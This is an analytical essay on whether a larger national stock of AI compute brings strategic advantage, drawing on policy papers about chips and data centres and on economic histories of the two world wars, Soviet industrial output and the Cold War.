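# Does a larger stock of AI compute give a state strategic advantage?

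## What compute is, and what it would mean for it to bring strategic advantage

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it is in large data centres full of specialised chips. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and governments in the Gulf, Europe and East Asia have since backed big data-centre projects of their own. Many of the officials and analysts behind such policies treat a country's stock of chips as a measure of its future power, as their predecessors did with steel or oil. They may be right, but much has to happen before owning chips helps a state get something it wants from a rival.

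### Chips, data centres, training and inference

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with what the user types. The procedure is mostly a vast number of multiplications and additions, many of which can be done at the same time. AI chips suit this work because they have thousands of small units that calculate in parallel, while an ordinary processor has far fewer, more versatile ones. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips.

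Chips differ so much in performance that simply counting them is misleading. Lennart Heim estimated in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, to match 100,000 Nvidia B200s. Analysts therefore often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2023 model) that would have the same total performance.

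A large AI job needs many chips working together. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes data centres with tens of thousands of interconnected chips, a massive and continuous supply of electricity, and cooling equipment. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, one site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity.

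Developers use these machines mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by having it predict, say, the next word of a text, measuring the error, adjusting the model's weights slightly to reduce it, and repeating this across an enormous body of text. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or write a piece of code. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model, so the bill grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds research experiments, generating artificial training data, and further tuning models after the first round of training. All of these uses compete for the same chips.

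Heim compares a country with a modest stock of chips to a firm with few production lines. The firm can still make an excellent product, but not in large numbers, and it cannot try many new designs. The country can likewise build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, but may lack the capacity to deploy it across its whole economy.

### Why analysts count chips

AI also depends on skilled people, data and algorithms (the methods for building and running models). Chips get the attention partly because governments can regulate them, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four reasons why. Large data centres are detectable because they use so much power. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, whereas a data set, an algorithm or a finished model can leave a country as a file. Computing power is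 quantifiable, so one party can report a figure and another can check it. And the supply chain is concentrated. According to IAPS, Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the AI chip market, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 per cent of the most advanced chip fabrication. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines TSMC relies on. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors add that a data centre is useful from the day it opens, whereas a country needs years to train a generation of engineers.

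These are good reasons to use chips as a policy tool but weaker reasons to use them as a measure of power, because how easily something can be counted has no bearing on how much it matters. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas complains of "legibility theater", in which analysts measure whatever they can easily quantify. Harithas has in mind analysts who follow semiconductor news and lose sight of AI, but the complaint also applies to chip totals, as Harithas partly concedes later in the paper.

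"A country's compute" can mean either the chips on its territory or the chips its companies own, wherever they are. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a data centre Microsoft builds in Kenya is still largely foreign-run, though Kenya can tax and inspect it.

### Power as resources and power as outcomes

Joseph Nye, in *The Future of Power* (2011), defined power as "the ability to affect others to produce the outcomes one wants". In everyday talk, the word can also mean a state's resources, such as its people, money, tanks and chips, or its outcomes, meaning whether it gets its way. Conversion is the process that leads from resources to outcomes.

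Nye's definition matches neither usage exactly, and Nicholas Kitchen's *Methods of National Power Analysis* (2026) explains why that is a merit. Power is distinct from its successful exercise, since few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, although it failed to achieve its aims there. Power is also distinct from the resources behind it. Kitchen compares resources to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which can make people drunk but does so only if somebody drinks it, and then to a degree that depends on the drinker and the company. On this view, power makes success more likely but does not guarantee it. Strategic advantage therefore means a state's greater ability to get its way against a rival in war, bargaining or long-run competition. One lost war does not refute a claim that a state had the advantage, though a series of them should.

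A state with ample resources can still fail to get what it wants, which David Baldwin called the "paradox of unrealized power" in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). One explanation is that the state lacked the skill or the will to use its resources. Baldwin preferred the explanation that it had the wrong resources for the task, like a player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Nuclear weapons, for example, may deter a nuclear attack but do nothing to win over villagers in a distant country. Money converts easily into almost anything for sale, and Baldwin thought that no political resource comes near it in this respect. We therefore can't judge whether something is a power resource, or how good a one, without specifying who is trying to get whom to do what.

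Both explanations carry over to compute. A state may use its chips badly, for example by leaving them in a warehouse because it lacks the electricity to run them. Or it may use them well and find that the dispute depends on something else, such as control of a mineral that the other side mines. States may also want different things from the same chips. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work). If that is so, ranking the United States and China by progress towards AGI leaves out much of what Beijing is trying to do.

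### Three claims of different strength

People who call compute a source of power may mean that it is necessary for frontier AI, that a larger share of it gives a larger advantage, or that shares of compute decide the contest between states. Evidence for one of these claims often does little to support the others.

Hardly anyone disputes that a state needs compute to build advanced AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call compute essential to transformative AI and quote researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing: "No chip, no AI." Anton Leicht, a critic of national data-centre programmes, agrees that training a frontier model takes huge amounts of compute, along with top talent. But this only distinguishes states that have enough compute from those that don't. It is no reason to expect one of two well-supplied rivals to beat the other. Harithas judged that China could probably assemble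 clusters as large as the biggest that American developers were then using, about 100,000 chips, and keep matching them for some time.

The claim about shares also requires that extra chips keep helping a country once it has enough to build a good model. Heim holds this view most clearly, arguing that China may match American models but that this will not be strategically decisive, because the country with more compute can use more AI across its economy. IAPS quotes a researcher as saying that "owning more will always be good". The Carnegie paper comes close to this view when it says that economic and military power will increasingly track AI capability, though it also says that hosting compute does not guarantee a country control over AI.

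In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht disputes this claim for middle-sized powers. Leicht argues that most of them are buying too few chips to matter in the world market and have no plan for using them, so a somewhat larger stock may bring them nothing. This is compatible with Heim's view of the United States, but it suggests that the benefits of extra compute come in steps, with no gain between them.

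Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in Kevin Wang's interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025) that technological leadership in past industrial revolutions went to the countries that spread new general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, whether or not they monopolised the inventions. Heim and Ding both treat wide use as central, but Heim thinks chips are the main limit on it, while Ding thinks the main limits are engineering skills and the institutions that teach them. Both think the United States is well placed, so American success would not show which of them is right. A country with many chips but few skilled engineers, or the reverse, would be a better test.

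The strongest claim is that compute shares decide the contest, and few people make it without reservation. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) comes closest. Its model of competition between states assumes that a nation's total zettaFLOPS determine both its AI sovereignty and its national power in the newer, more autonomous kind of AI. (A zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion calculations a second.) The paper does not test this assumption. It also adds the number of frontier models to its measure of power, which fits poorly with the assumption that total compute determines power.

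Harithas's position is harder to classify. The CSIS paper proposes compute as "the principal unit of measurement" in technological competition between the United States and China, and ends by saying that scale "is the game itself". In between, Harithas writes that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to keep up, rather than the national total. The two positions are consistent if Harithas means that large totals become necessary only later, once a single training run needs millions of chips. Even then, the paper leaves the outcome uncertain, because China might find a cheaper technical route.

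### From chips to outcomes

Turning a stock of chips into a strategic result takes several steps. A state, or the companies within it, must get the chips powered and running. Developers must use that running capacity to build good models. Firms, agencies and armed forces must then put the models to use, and that use must change what happens between the state and its rivals.

The table uses invented numbers for two hypothetical states, A and B, to show how a lead in compute can shrink on the way to strategic advantage.

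| Step | State A | State B | A's lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 700 | 100 | 7.0 to 1 |
| Share of chips powered and running | 60% | 90% | 4.7 to 1 |
| Useful AI work per running chip | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Share of that work that strengthens the economy or the armed forces | 25% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 |

The last column multiplies the ratios, giving 7 × (0.60 ÷ 0.90) × (1.0 ÷ 1.2) × (0.25 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 1.9. State A loses most of its lead, although State B never overtakes it. If the two figures in the bottom row were swapped, so that A made better use of its AI, A's lead would end at 7.8 to 1, larger than the 7 to 1 it started with.

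The steps also differ in how much of A's lead they can remove. When A runs 60 per cent of its chips, it still leads by 4.2 to 1 even if B runs all of its own. The step from models to use can remove more, because a country that applies its AI badly may waste nearly all of it.

The table has no row for outcomes because no general ratio exists for them. A lead of 1.9 to 1 may be plenty if A and B are selling AI services to third countries, but too little if A wants to force a concession and B need only hold out.

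A gap like the invented one exists. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, puts American compute at roughly seven times China's and the lead of American laboratories at six to nine months. The first figure is a ratio and the second a length of time, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap. But *Why America Wins*, from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a reason the lead in models should be smaller than the lead in chips. Many companies share each country's chips, and the quality of a model depends on how much compute a single project has. A country with a fraction of its rival's total can therefore close some of the distance by concentrating its compute in fewer projects.

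The multiplication treats the steps as independent, but they affect one another. State A may run only 60 per cent of its chips because it owns 700 of them and its electricity grid cannot power them all. If B had 700 chips, its rate would probably fall as well. Wang notes that American laboratories earn more and that their compute attracts engineers, many of them from China, so a lead in chips improves the later steps too. However, IAPS cites John Villasenor of Brookings, who holds that scarcity has driven Chinese companies to more efficient training methods, in which case B's figure of 1.2 would be partly a result of its small stock. The institute replies that countries are striking deals to import chips and that none puts a tariff on them to become more efficient. This is a fair answer to the claim that having fewer chips is better overall, but it doesn't rebut the narrower claim that a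 shortage can raise the work done per chip.

For these reasons the product is an accounting device rather than a law. It fails most clearly where one input limits another. When the inputs are multiplied, 10 per cent more chips always makes the product 10 per cent larger, but a real data centre can run only as many chips as it has electricity for. Clancy and Naugle build such limits into their model, in which a nation strong in chips grows for a while and then stops for lack of power or water. Past that point, more chips add nothing until the limiting supply increases.

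## How industrial output decided the two world wars

The best evidence that productive resources win contests between states comes from 1914 to 1945, when the coalition with the bigger economy won both world wars. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) divides the second war into two periods. Until the end of 1941, or some months into 1942 in some theatres, Germany, Italy and Japan (the Axis) beat economically larger opponents through surprise, speed and better fighting. But they failed to win outright, mostly because of their own military failures, and the war became one of attrition, in which each side tried to destroy soldiers and equipment faster than the other could replace them. The Allies, led by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had the resources for that kind of war, and in Harrison's view economics then decided the outcome.

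### From GDP to weapons

Harrison measures economic size by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. GDP limits what a government can spend on a war, though some governments get much closer to the limit than others. The GDP ratios in the table are Harrison's estimates for the great powers. The war-spending ratio compares the two sides' total spending, calculated by multiplying each country's GDP by Harrison's figure for the share of national income its government spent on the war.

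| Year | Allied to Axis GDP | Allied to Axis war spending | Soviet to German GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | – | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | – | 0.8 |

The dashes mark years without a complete set of spending shares. The spending ratios are rough because the price bases differ and some American supplies are probably counted twice, once as American spending and again as British or Soviet spending. Harrison (1988) had warned about this double counting in *Resource mobilization for World War II*. Both Allied ratios also count the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies from the start, although neither was at war with Germany in 1940.

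Even so, the Allied lead in GDP barely changed from 1940 to 1943, while the lead in war spending grew from nothing to more than two to one. The Allies had mobilised, directing a larger share of national resources to the war. In 1941 Germany spent 52 per cent of its national income on the war and the United States 11 per cent. By 1943 the American share had risen to 42 per cent, and the American economy was more than three times the size of Germany's.

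Between 1942 and 1944 the Allies built 184,000 tanks to the Axis's 40,000, or 4.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.5 for major warships, 3.1 for guns and 2.6 for combat aircraft. These leads are larger than the lead in spending, partly because the Allies spent a larger share of their money on equipment. In 1942 the United States spent 3.9 times as much on munitions as on military pay and the Soviet Union 2.6 times as much, while Germany spent slightly less on munitions than on pay. Allied factories also made a few standard designs in huge runs. Much of German industry relied on small firms and skilled craftsmen who kept improving the product, and began to switch to mass production only in 1942 or 1943. German weapons were often better, but Germany built too few of them.

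A small economy could not make up for its size by devoting a larger share of its output to war. Japan spent 76 per cent of its GDP on the war in 1944 and was still far outproduced, because, as Harrison puts it, "a high percentage of a small quantity was still a small quantity". A large economy could also survive a lot of waste. By mid-1942 the American government had signed war contracts worth more than the whole national product of 1941, and officers were warning of tanks without guns and ships without steel plate. Germany had made similar mistakes in 1917, when half-finished munitions plants stood idle for lack of coal and workers. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) argues that these mistakes helped to ruin the German war economy but did little harm to the American one.

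### Why poor countries broke down

A large GDP contributed less to a war effort if a large, poor population produced it. Before 1914 Britain's colonies, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada, had about eight times Britain's population and roughly the same total output. But the colonial population needed most of that output to live, and London had few means of taxing the rest. Broadberry and Harrison (2008), in *Economics of the World Wars*, therefore treat income per head as a multiplier of size, because richer countries raised more soldiers, taxes and weapons than poorer countries with the same GDP.

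The First World War is their clearest case. In November 1914 the Allies, chiefly Britain, France and Russia, had 2.9 times the GDP of the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners), counting colonies on both sides. By November 1918, with the United States in the war and Russia out of it, they had 4.6 times as much. During the war the Allies mobilised 41 million soldiers and the Central Powers 25.6 million. The Allies made 2.1 times as many machine guns, 2.6 times as many aircraft, and 8,919 tanks to the Central Powers' 100, but the Central Powers made more field guns, 82,400 to 59,900.

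Russia belonged to the richer alliance, but in 1917 it became the first great power to break down. Austria-Hungary came next and then Germany, so the three fell in order of income per head, starting with the poorest. Many observers had expected the opposite, because most Russians grew their own food, while Britain imported much of what it ate and seemed easy to starve.

Peasant farmers behaved differently than expected. Mobilisation took young men and horses from the farms, while the army needed more food from them. Peasants sold grain mainly to buy cloth, tools and other manufactured goods, which the small industrial sector had stopped making because it was supplying the army. So peasants ate their produce or hoarded it. Governments fed the soldiers first, because hungry soldiers won't fight, and the towns went short even where the country had enough food. Several governments then held down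 the prices they paid to farmers, which made farmers even less willing to sell. Hunger in the towns led to revolution. Britain and the United States paid their farmers more and got more food. France, which still had many peasants, began to follow the same course as Russia, but support from its allies kept it going.

Harrison checked the pattern with regressions, which estimate how one quantity varies with others. In fourteen cases from the two wars, a country with twice the income per head of another shifted roughly 19 percentage points more of its GDP into government or military spending in its first full year of war, after allowing for its distance from the fighting and for the Soviet economic system. The link between income and wartime output growth is weaker. Across twenty cases, income per head and which war it was account for about three fifths of the variation in growth, but the effect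 of income disappears once distance is included. The richest countries were mostly far from the front, and with so few cases the regressions can't separate the effect of wealth from that of distance.

Although Britain was neither large nor self-sufficient, it mobilised more than half of its national income in the Second World War without serious shortages of food or power, because it had ships, an efficient administration, and overseas suppliers. The Allied navies confined Germany and Italy to overland trade with nearby neutral countries, whose combined GDP was little more than half that of the neutral economies open to the Allies, mainly in Latin America. Blockade hurt Italy and Japan most, since both depended on imported fuel and materials. Italy's war spending never exceeded 23 per cent of national income.

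Conquest was a poor substitute for trade. Measured by prewar output, the territory under Allied control in 1942 produced only 1.3 times as much as the territory under Axis control, or 1.1 times as much without China. But incomes fell in the territory the Axis conquered. Germany took 30 to 40 per cent of the national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, and far less from the poor farmland in the east that it had gone to war to get. France alone supplied as much food as the whole of the occupied Soviet Union.

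The Allies also pooled their resources, which the Axis powers did little of. In the first war, the United States lent money to Britain, France and Italy, and Britain and France lent to Russia. In the second, the United States shipped vehicles, materials, fuel and food to Britain and the Soviet Union without charge under the Lend-Lease program. Rich countries supplied equipment while others did more of the fighting, so the coalition got more military power from its joint GDP than its members would have separately.

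### Why the Soviet economy held in 1942

The Soviet Union won, although on this account it should have lost. It was poor, and its prewar GDP was about equal to Germany's. The German invasion of June 1941 helped to cut its output by a third within two years, and by 1942 its economy was 0.7 times the size of Germany's. Russia had collapsed in 1917 while facing only part of the German army. Yet in 1942 the Soviet Union made about four times as many tanks as Germany, three times as many guns and nearly twice as many combat aircraft, although on the rough arithmetic above its government was spending well under two thirds as much on the war.

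Part of the explanation is industrial. The Soviet Union had been rearming heavily since the early 1930s and had placed military orders across civilian industry, so many ordinary factories could switch to weapons quickly. When the Germans advanced, officials and workers moved defence plants east, often without waiting for instructions from Moscow. Output per worker in the arms industry rose far above its peacetime level. The government took the resources for this from civilians, whose living standards fell about 40 per cent below their prewar level.

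The tsarist war effort collapsed over food in the First World War, when Russian peasants fed themselves first and left soldiers and workers to compete for the rest. Stalin later forced the peasants into collective farms, which caused terrible suffering in peacetime but gave the state control of the harvest. In the Second World War, the state therefore fed the army and war workers first and left the peasants what remained.

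Even so, Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, thinks the Soviet war effort nearly collapsed in 1942, and uses a simple model to explain how that could have happened. Citizens either serve the war effort ("mice") or look after themselves, for instance by stealing food or deserting ("rats"), and they choose whichever leaves them better off. When there are few rats, there is plenty to steal. As their number grows, there is less to take and a greater risk of punishment, so theft levels off and the war effort continues despite it. But if the number of rats passes a higher threshold, which Harrison calls the point of collapse, defeat begins to look likely, and people seize land and machinery in the hope that the invader will let them keep it. Each new rat makes defeat more probable, which creates more rats, until nobody is left to hold the front.

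A rich country fighting a weak enemy is far from collapse, but in 1942 the Soviet Union had lost so much that it was close. Collective farmers were secretly agreeing how to divide the fields before the Germans arrived, and in October 1941, with the enemy a few kilometres away, crowds in Moscow rioted and looted. Stalin punished disloyalty more harshly, for example by putting military police behind the lines to shoot soldiers who retreated without orders. Hitler offered ordinary Russians almost nothing, which gave them less reason to change sides. American and British aid, worth about 5 per cent of Soviet output in 1942 and 10 per cent in each of the next two years, made it a little easier to stay loyal. Stalin told Nikita Khrushchev, a later Soviet leader, that the country would have lost without the aid.

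Harrison can't say how near the threshold was, so the model can't show that any one of these things was decisive. Harrison concedes a good deal to the historian Richard Overy, who had complained that an account built on production leaves no room for morale, politics, technology and organisation. Harrison still holds that problems in these areas were easier to solve with ample resources, and fatal only without them. But Harrison agrees that Overy's factors decided the outcome on the eastern front, where the two economies were too closely matched to do so.

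### France in 1940

The fall of France looks like the clearest counterexample. In 1939 Britain and France together had more soldiers than Germany and Austria and a GDP about a fifth larger. Germany beat them in a few weeks in 1940.

Germany did have more weapons, though. The American economist Raymond Goldsmith, who had worked on war production in Washington, estimated that Germany made as many munitions by value between 1935 and 1939 as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined. In 1940 it made about 1.7 times as many as Britain. Goldsmith's figures leave out France, but Harrison describes French rearmament as limited too. In 1938 Britain spent 7 per cent of its national income on defence and Germany spent 17 per cent. The defeat of France is therefore strong evidence that GDP is a poor guide to who wins a short war, but only weak evidence against weapons output as a source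 of victory. These figures don't show how much of the result was due to German equipment and how much to German skill.

The Allies were not economically superior throughout the first period, which complicates Harrison's description of it. Excluding colonies, Britain and France had a small economic lead over Germany until France surrendered in June 1940. For the next year, Britain fought Germany and Italy with little more than half their combined GDP. The Allies gained a large lead only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the United States, and the Axis kept winning for some months after that.

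### Did the Allies squander their lead?

The historian Niall Ferguson accepts that the Allies had an overwhelming economic advantage in 1914, but argues that they took four years to win because they mismanaged it, calling it "an advantage squandered". Broadberry and Harrison see much truth in this, but reply that the advantage was smaller than it looked. Counting only the great powers, the Allied lead in GDP in November 1914 was 1.8 to 1, not 2.9 to 1, and even that counts the output of Russia's peasants at full value. Average income was lower on the Allied side than on the German side until America replaced Russia. Allied generals and ministers may still have mismanaged this smaller advantage.

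Ferguson (2006), in *The Second World War as an Economic Disaster*, similarly argues that the Axis had no realistic chance in the second war, but that the Allies suffered enormous losses in defeating it. Those losses were very uneven, with about 25 million Soviet citizens killed, while Americans supplied much of the equipment and lost comparatively few lives. A coalition's lead in output may be large enough to win a war and still leave one of its members in ruins.

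### O'Brien and the air and sea war

Phillips O'Brien, a historian of strategy, agrees that equipment mattered more than infantry numbers, but thinks most historians look for its effects in the wrong place. In a VoxEU column, he notes that German ground forces received only about a third of the country's munitions, while aircraft took half or more. According to *World War II*, Harrison's (2015) review of O'Brien's book, air and naval equipment made up 83 per cent of munitions in Japan, 74 per cent in the United States, 65 per cent in both Germany and Britain, and 33 per cent in the Soviet Union in 1943 or 1944.

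The great land battles destroyed little of this output. By O'Brien's estimate, German losses of armoured vehicles at Kursk in 1943, one of the largest tank battles ever fought, came to about 0.2 per cent of a year's output. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research reveals air and sea strategy behind victory in WWII*, tank losses at Kursk and at El Alamein in Egypt together came to about 0.3 per cent. Allied aircraft and ships did more damage before the weapons reached a battlefield. They bombed factories and cut off raw materials, preventing weapons from being built. They also cut fuel supplies, which left Axis pilots with too little training, and many crashed on the way to the front. In the second half of 1943 Anglo-American bombing held German aircraft production about 10 per cent below plan.

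O'Brien's argument challenges the importance of the eastern front more than the importance of output. Harrison, who had long stressed the eastern front, concedes part of that position and defends the rest. Germany could replace lost tanks, but at Stalingrad it also lost 800,000 men and had to give up territory it had gone to war to take. If the Soviet Union had lost, the air and sea war would have become far harder for the Allies. Drawing on economics, Harrison suggests that each country shifted effort between ships, planes and infantry until a little more of any one would have helped about as much as a little more of another. In that case, no single theatre decided the war.

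If bombing and blockade held down German and Japanese output, as O'Brien's evidence suggests, then the Allied lead in production in 1944 was partly a result of winning as well as a cause of it. This problem affects the 1942 figures less, and the Allies already led then by 2.6 to 1 in combat aircraft and 6.7 to 1 in tanks.

### When output was enough

These wars are a guide to other contests only if the same conditions hold, most obviously that the contest lasts long enough for economic output to matter. Germany planned in 1914 and again in 1941 to win before its enemies could mobilise. Harrison argues that economics began to count when those plans failed, at the Marne in September 1914 and outside Moscow in late 1941. Until then, the aggressors had often been right to bet on a short war.

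Harrison thinks the Allies' lead also had to be big, because the more skilled German and Japanese forces would have gone on beating opponents of equal size and equipment throughout the war. Where the lead was small, as between Germany and the Soviet Union, choices made by governments and ordinary people could change the result.

Industrial output could decide the wars only because armies on both sides kept fighting. Harrison finds few cases in either war where an army's morale collapsed: the Russian in 1917, the French in 1940 and the Italian in 1941. More often, defeat made the losing side more determined. A state that can be persuaded to give in early, or that cares much less than its rival about the matter in dispute, may lose with most of its resources unused.

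Finally, governments had to be able to turn most of an economy over to war. Broadberry and Harrison think this was possible only for a few decades. Before 1914, most people were too poor to tax so heavily, and most states lacked the clerks, telegraphs and typewriters to organise the effort. Since 1945, nuclear weapons have given a small rich country or a large poor one the means to do devastating damage for a few billion dollars. An enemy with a much bigger economy cannot offset this threat by building more tanks.

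## When the side with more output did not win

In several long contests of the past century, the side with more people, more steel or a bigger economy lost or settled for a draw. Some of these countries had little output to spare for fighting, or produced the wrong things. The United States had plenty to spare in Korea and Vietnam but used only a small part of it. For most of the Cold War, greater American industrial output offered little protection against Soviet nuclear weapons.

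### Russia and China

On the eve of the First World War, Russia had the largest territory in the world, the third largest population and the fourth largest economy, according to *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012). By 1919 its average income had fallen to a level Europe had not seen since the Middle Ages. Russia lost to Germany despite having more land and people. Its total output was about the same as Germany's, much of it was food, and Germany made three to four times as much steel.

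VoxEU's *The role of economic factors* notes that Russia ran short of food long before it ran out of guns and shells. A count of its munitions in 1916 would therefore have given little warning of its collapse a year later.

*The Economics of World War I* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2005) attributes weak mobilisation to a low level of development, which also held China back in the 1930s. When Japan invaded in 1937, China had more than five times Japan's population and, on common estimates, nearly twice its GDP, but only about a third of its income per head. Japan made several million tonnes of steel a year, while China made almost none outside Manchuria, which Japan had already seized. By the end of 1938 Japan held Shanghai, Nanjing, Wuhan and most of the other big cities of the coast and the lower Yangtze.

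China's size did help it survive. Its government retreated inland to Chongqing and kept fighting, and Japan, with much of its army stuck in China, never found a way to end the war. China finished on the winning side in 1945, but mostly because the United States had beaten Japan at sea and from the air.

These cases fit a pattern that the political scientist Michael Beckley found in 381 battles since 1900, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010). Material resources, such as defence budgets, troops and equipment, predicted the winner no better than a coin toss, and income per head was the best predictor. His explanation is that a poor country can spend heavily on its armed forces and still lack the technology, infrastructure and educated leaders to use them well.

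The coin-toss result can be right even though the coalition with more tanks and aircraft won both world wars. A country's total stock of tanks is a poor guide to how many it has at a given battle, and an army can lose most of its early battles and still win the war, as the Soviet army did.

### Soviet steel and American computers

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of high output that brought little advantage. It is also unusually easy to check, because the American and Soviet statistical offices published their figures side by side. The table uses 1985 figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *USA/USSR* (1991).

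| Product | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet units per American unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (million tonnes) | 154.7 | 80.1 | 1.9 |
| Cement (million tonnes) | 130.8 | 70.7 | 1.9 |
| Metal-cutting machine tools | 181,800 | 94,900 | 1.9 |
| Industrial robots | 13,200 | 5,500 | 2.4 |
| Passenger cars | 1,332,000 | 8,185,000 | 0.16 |
| Personal computers | 8,800 | 6,750,000 | 0.001 |

Each office used its own definitions, so small differences between their figures are not meaningful. The American figures for machine tools and robots are for shipments rather than production, and those for computers are for sales, which may include imports.

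The Soviet lead in industrial output was in goods like steel and cement. The Soviet Union and the United States made about the same amount of steel in 1970, and within five years the Soviet Union was well ahead. But its economy as a whole was always much smaller. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, cite a CIA estimate that Soviet national product peaked at 57 per cent of the American level, in 1970, and many economists think even that is too high. So the Soviet Union lost the Cold War to a country that made less steel but had a larger economy.

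Tonnage also doesn't measure quality. In 1985 more than half of Soviet steel still came from open-hearth furnaces, an old and slow technology that supplied only 7 per cent of American steel. Brooks and Wohlforth describe Soviet goods that wore out so fast that the economy had to keep replacing them, and others that were useless from the start but still counted as output. They report that most economists suspect a Soviet-type economy growing at 3 per cent a year was not actually growing.

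Counts of more advanced goods were misleading too. In 1985 the Soviet Union made more than twice as many industrial robots as the United States, and nearly four times as many numerically controlled (program-controlled) metal-cutting tools. Part of the lead in robots may come from the broader Soviet definition, which included every type of programmed manipulator. Anyone who relied on these totals would have thought the Soviet Union was ahead in automation, while its own generals feared that it was falling behind in electronics.

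They had good reason to worry, since Soviet factories made 8,800 personal computers in 1985, while Americans bought 6.75 million. The Soviet figure leaves out larger computers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in computing as a whole. Soviet production grew to about 240,000 in 1989, but American companies had shipped 10 million the year before.

The Soviet Union also had more scientists and engineers than the United States, and it spent a growing share of its national income on research. Yet the number of foreign patents its scientists received fell by almost 11 per cent between 1981 and 1985. By the 1980s the country lagged behind the United States in 15 of the 20 technologies that American officials considered most important for weapons.

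The cost of being a superpower made all of this worse. In the early 1980s defence took about 40 per cent of the Soviet budget and 15 to 20 per cent of GDP, a far larger share than in the United States. The Soviet Union also sent oil, gas and raw materials to its allies in Eastern Europe in exchange for goods that cost more and were worse than those on the world market. Some political scientists therefore prefer to measure a country's net resources, after deducting costs like these, rather than its gross output.

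In the 1950s the Soviet Union caught up in missiles and thermonuclear weapons by concentrating money and scientists on them. Some generals in the early 1980s wanted to do the same for microelectronics. But the earlier campaign came during the best years of Soviet growth, and in the 1980s the economy had few resources to spare. Microelectronics was also harder to develop alone. Western companies shared the cost and risk of research through alliances and spread production across many countries, and the Soviet Union had no part in this. The alliances were most common in fields that modern weapons depended on, such as computers, aerospace and telecommunications.

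### Did decline end the Cold War?

Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that material resources did largely decide the Cold War, through Soviet economic decline rather than military defeat. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, worsened sharply in the mid-1970s, and halved between 1975 and 1980. Many scholars of international relations had put more weight on ideas. In their accounts, Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, and his advisers came to see the West as something to join rather than oppose. These scholars accept that the Soviet economy was in trouble, but say that the decline was fairly mild in the mid-1980s and that cutting back abroad was only one possible response.

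The order of events is the best evidence against the view that new ideas were the main cause of the Soviet retreat. Records of the Politburo, the committee that ran the country, show that leaders who were not reformers worried about declining power from 1980 onwards. Leonid Brezhnev's government ruled out sending troops to put down the Polish protest movement in 1980 and 1981 because the Soviet Union could not afford it. Gorbachev began by increasing military spending and escalating the war in Afghanistan, hoping that faster growth would pay for both. In 1986 he told the Politburo that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". The growth did not come, and the budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of GDP in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988. In December 1988 he announced a cut of half a million troops without asking for anything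 in return. If new ideas had been the main cause, the big changes should have come sooner.

Still, economic decline alone can't explain why the Soviet Union changed course. North Korea has not changed course, despite carrying a very heavy military burden through a worse economic collapse. Brooks and Wohlforth could fairly reply that slow growth was so painful for Moscow because it was trying to keep level with the United States, which North Korea has never tried to do. In the decade before 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, from a much higher starting point.

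They also admit that decline doesn't explain why Gorbachev wanted closer economic ties with the West and not just lower costs. They argue that staying outside the new international system of production had become much more expensive. This seems plausible for trade and technology, but it less obviously explains why Moscow let its Eastern European allies go without using force.

### Vietnam and Korea

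The United States had enough weapons throughout the Vietnam War, but it ran short of resolve and lost to a far poorer country. Resolve is how much a government and its people will sacrifice to get what they want. Ray Cline, a former CIA official, included national will in an index of power in 1977, but the same country may have great resolve in one dispute and very little in another.

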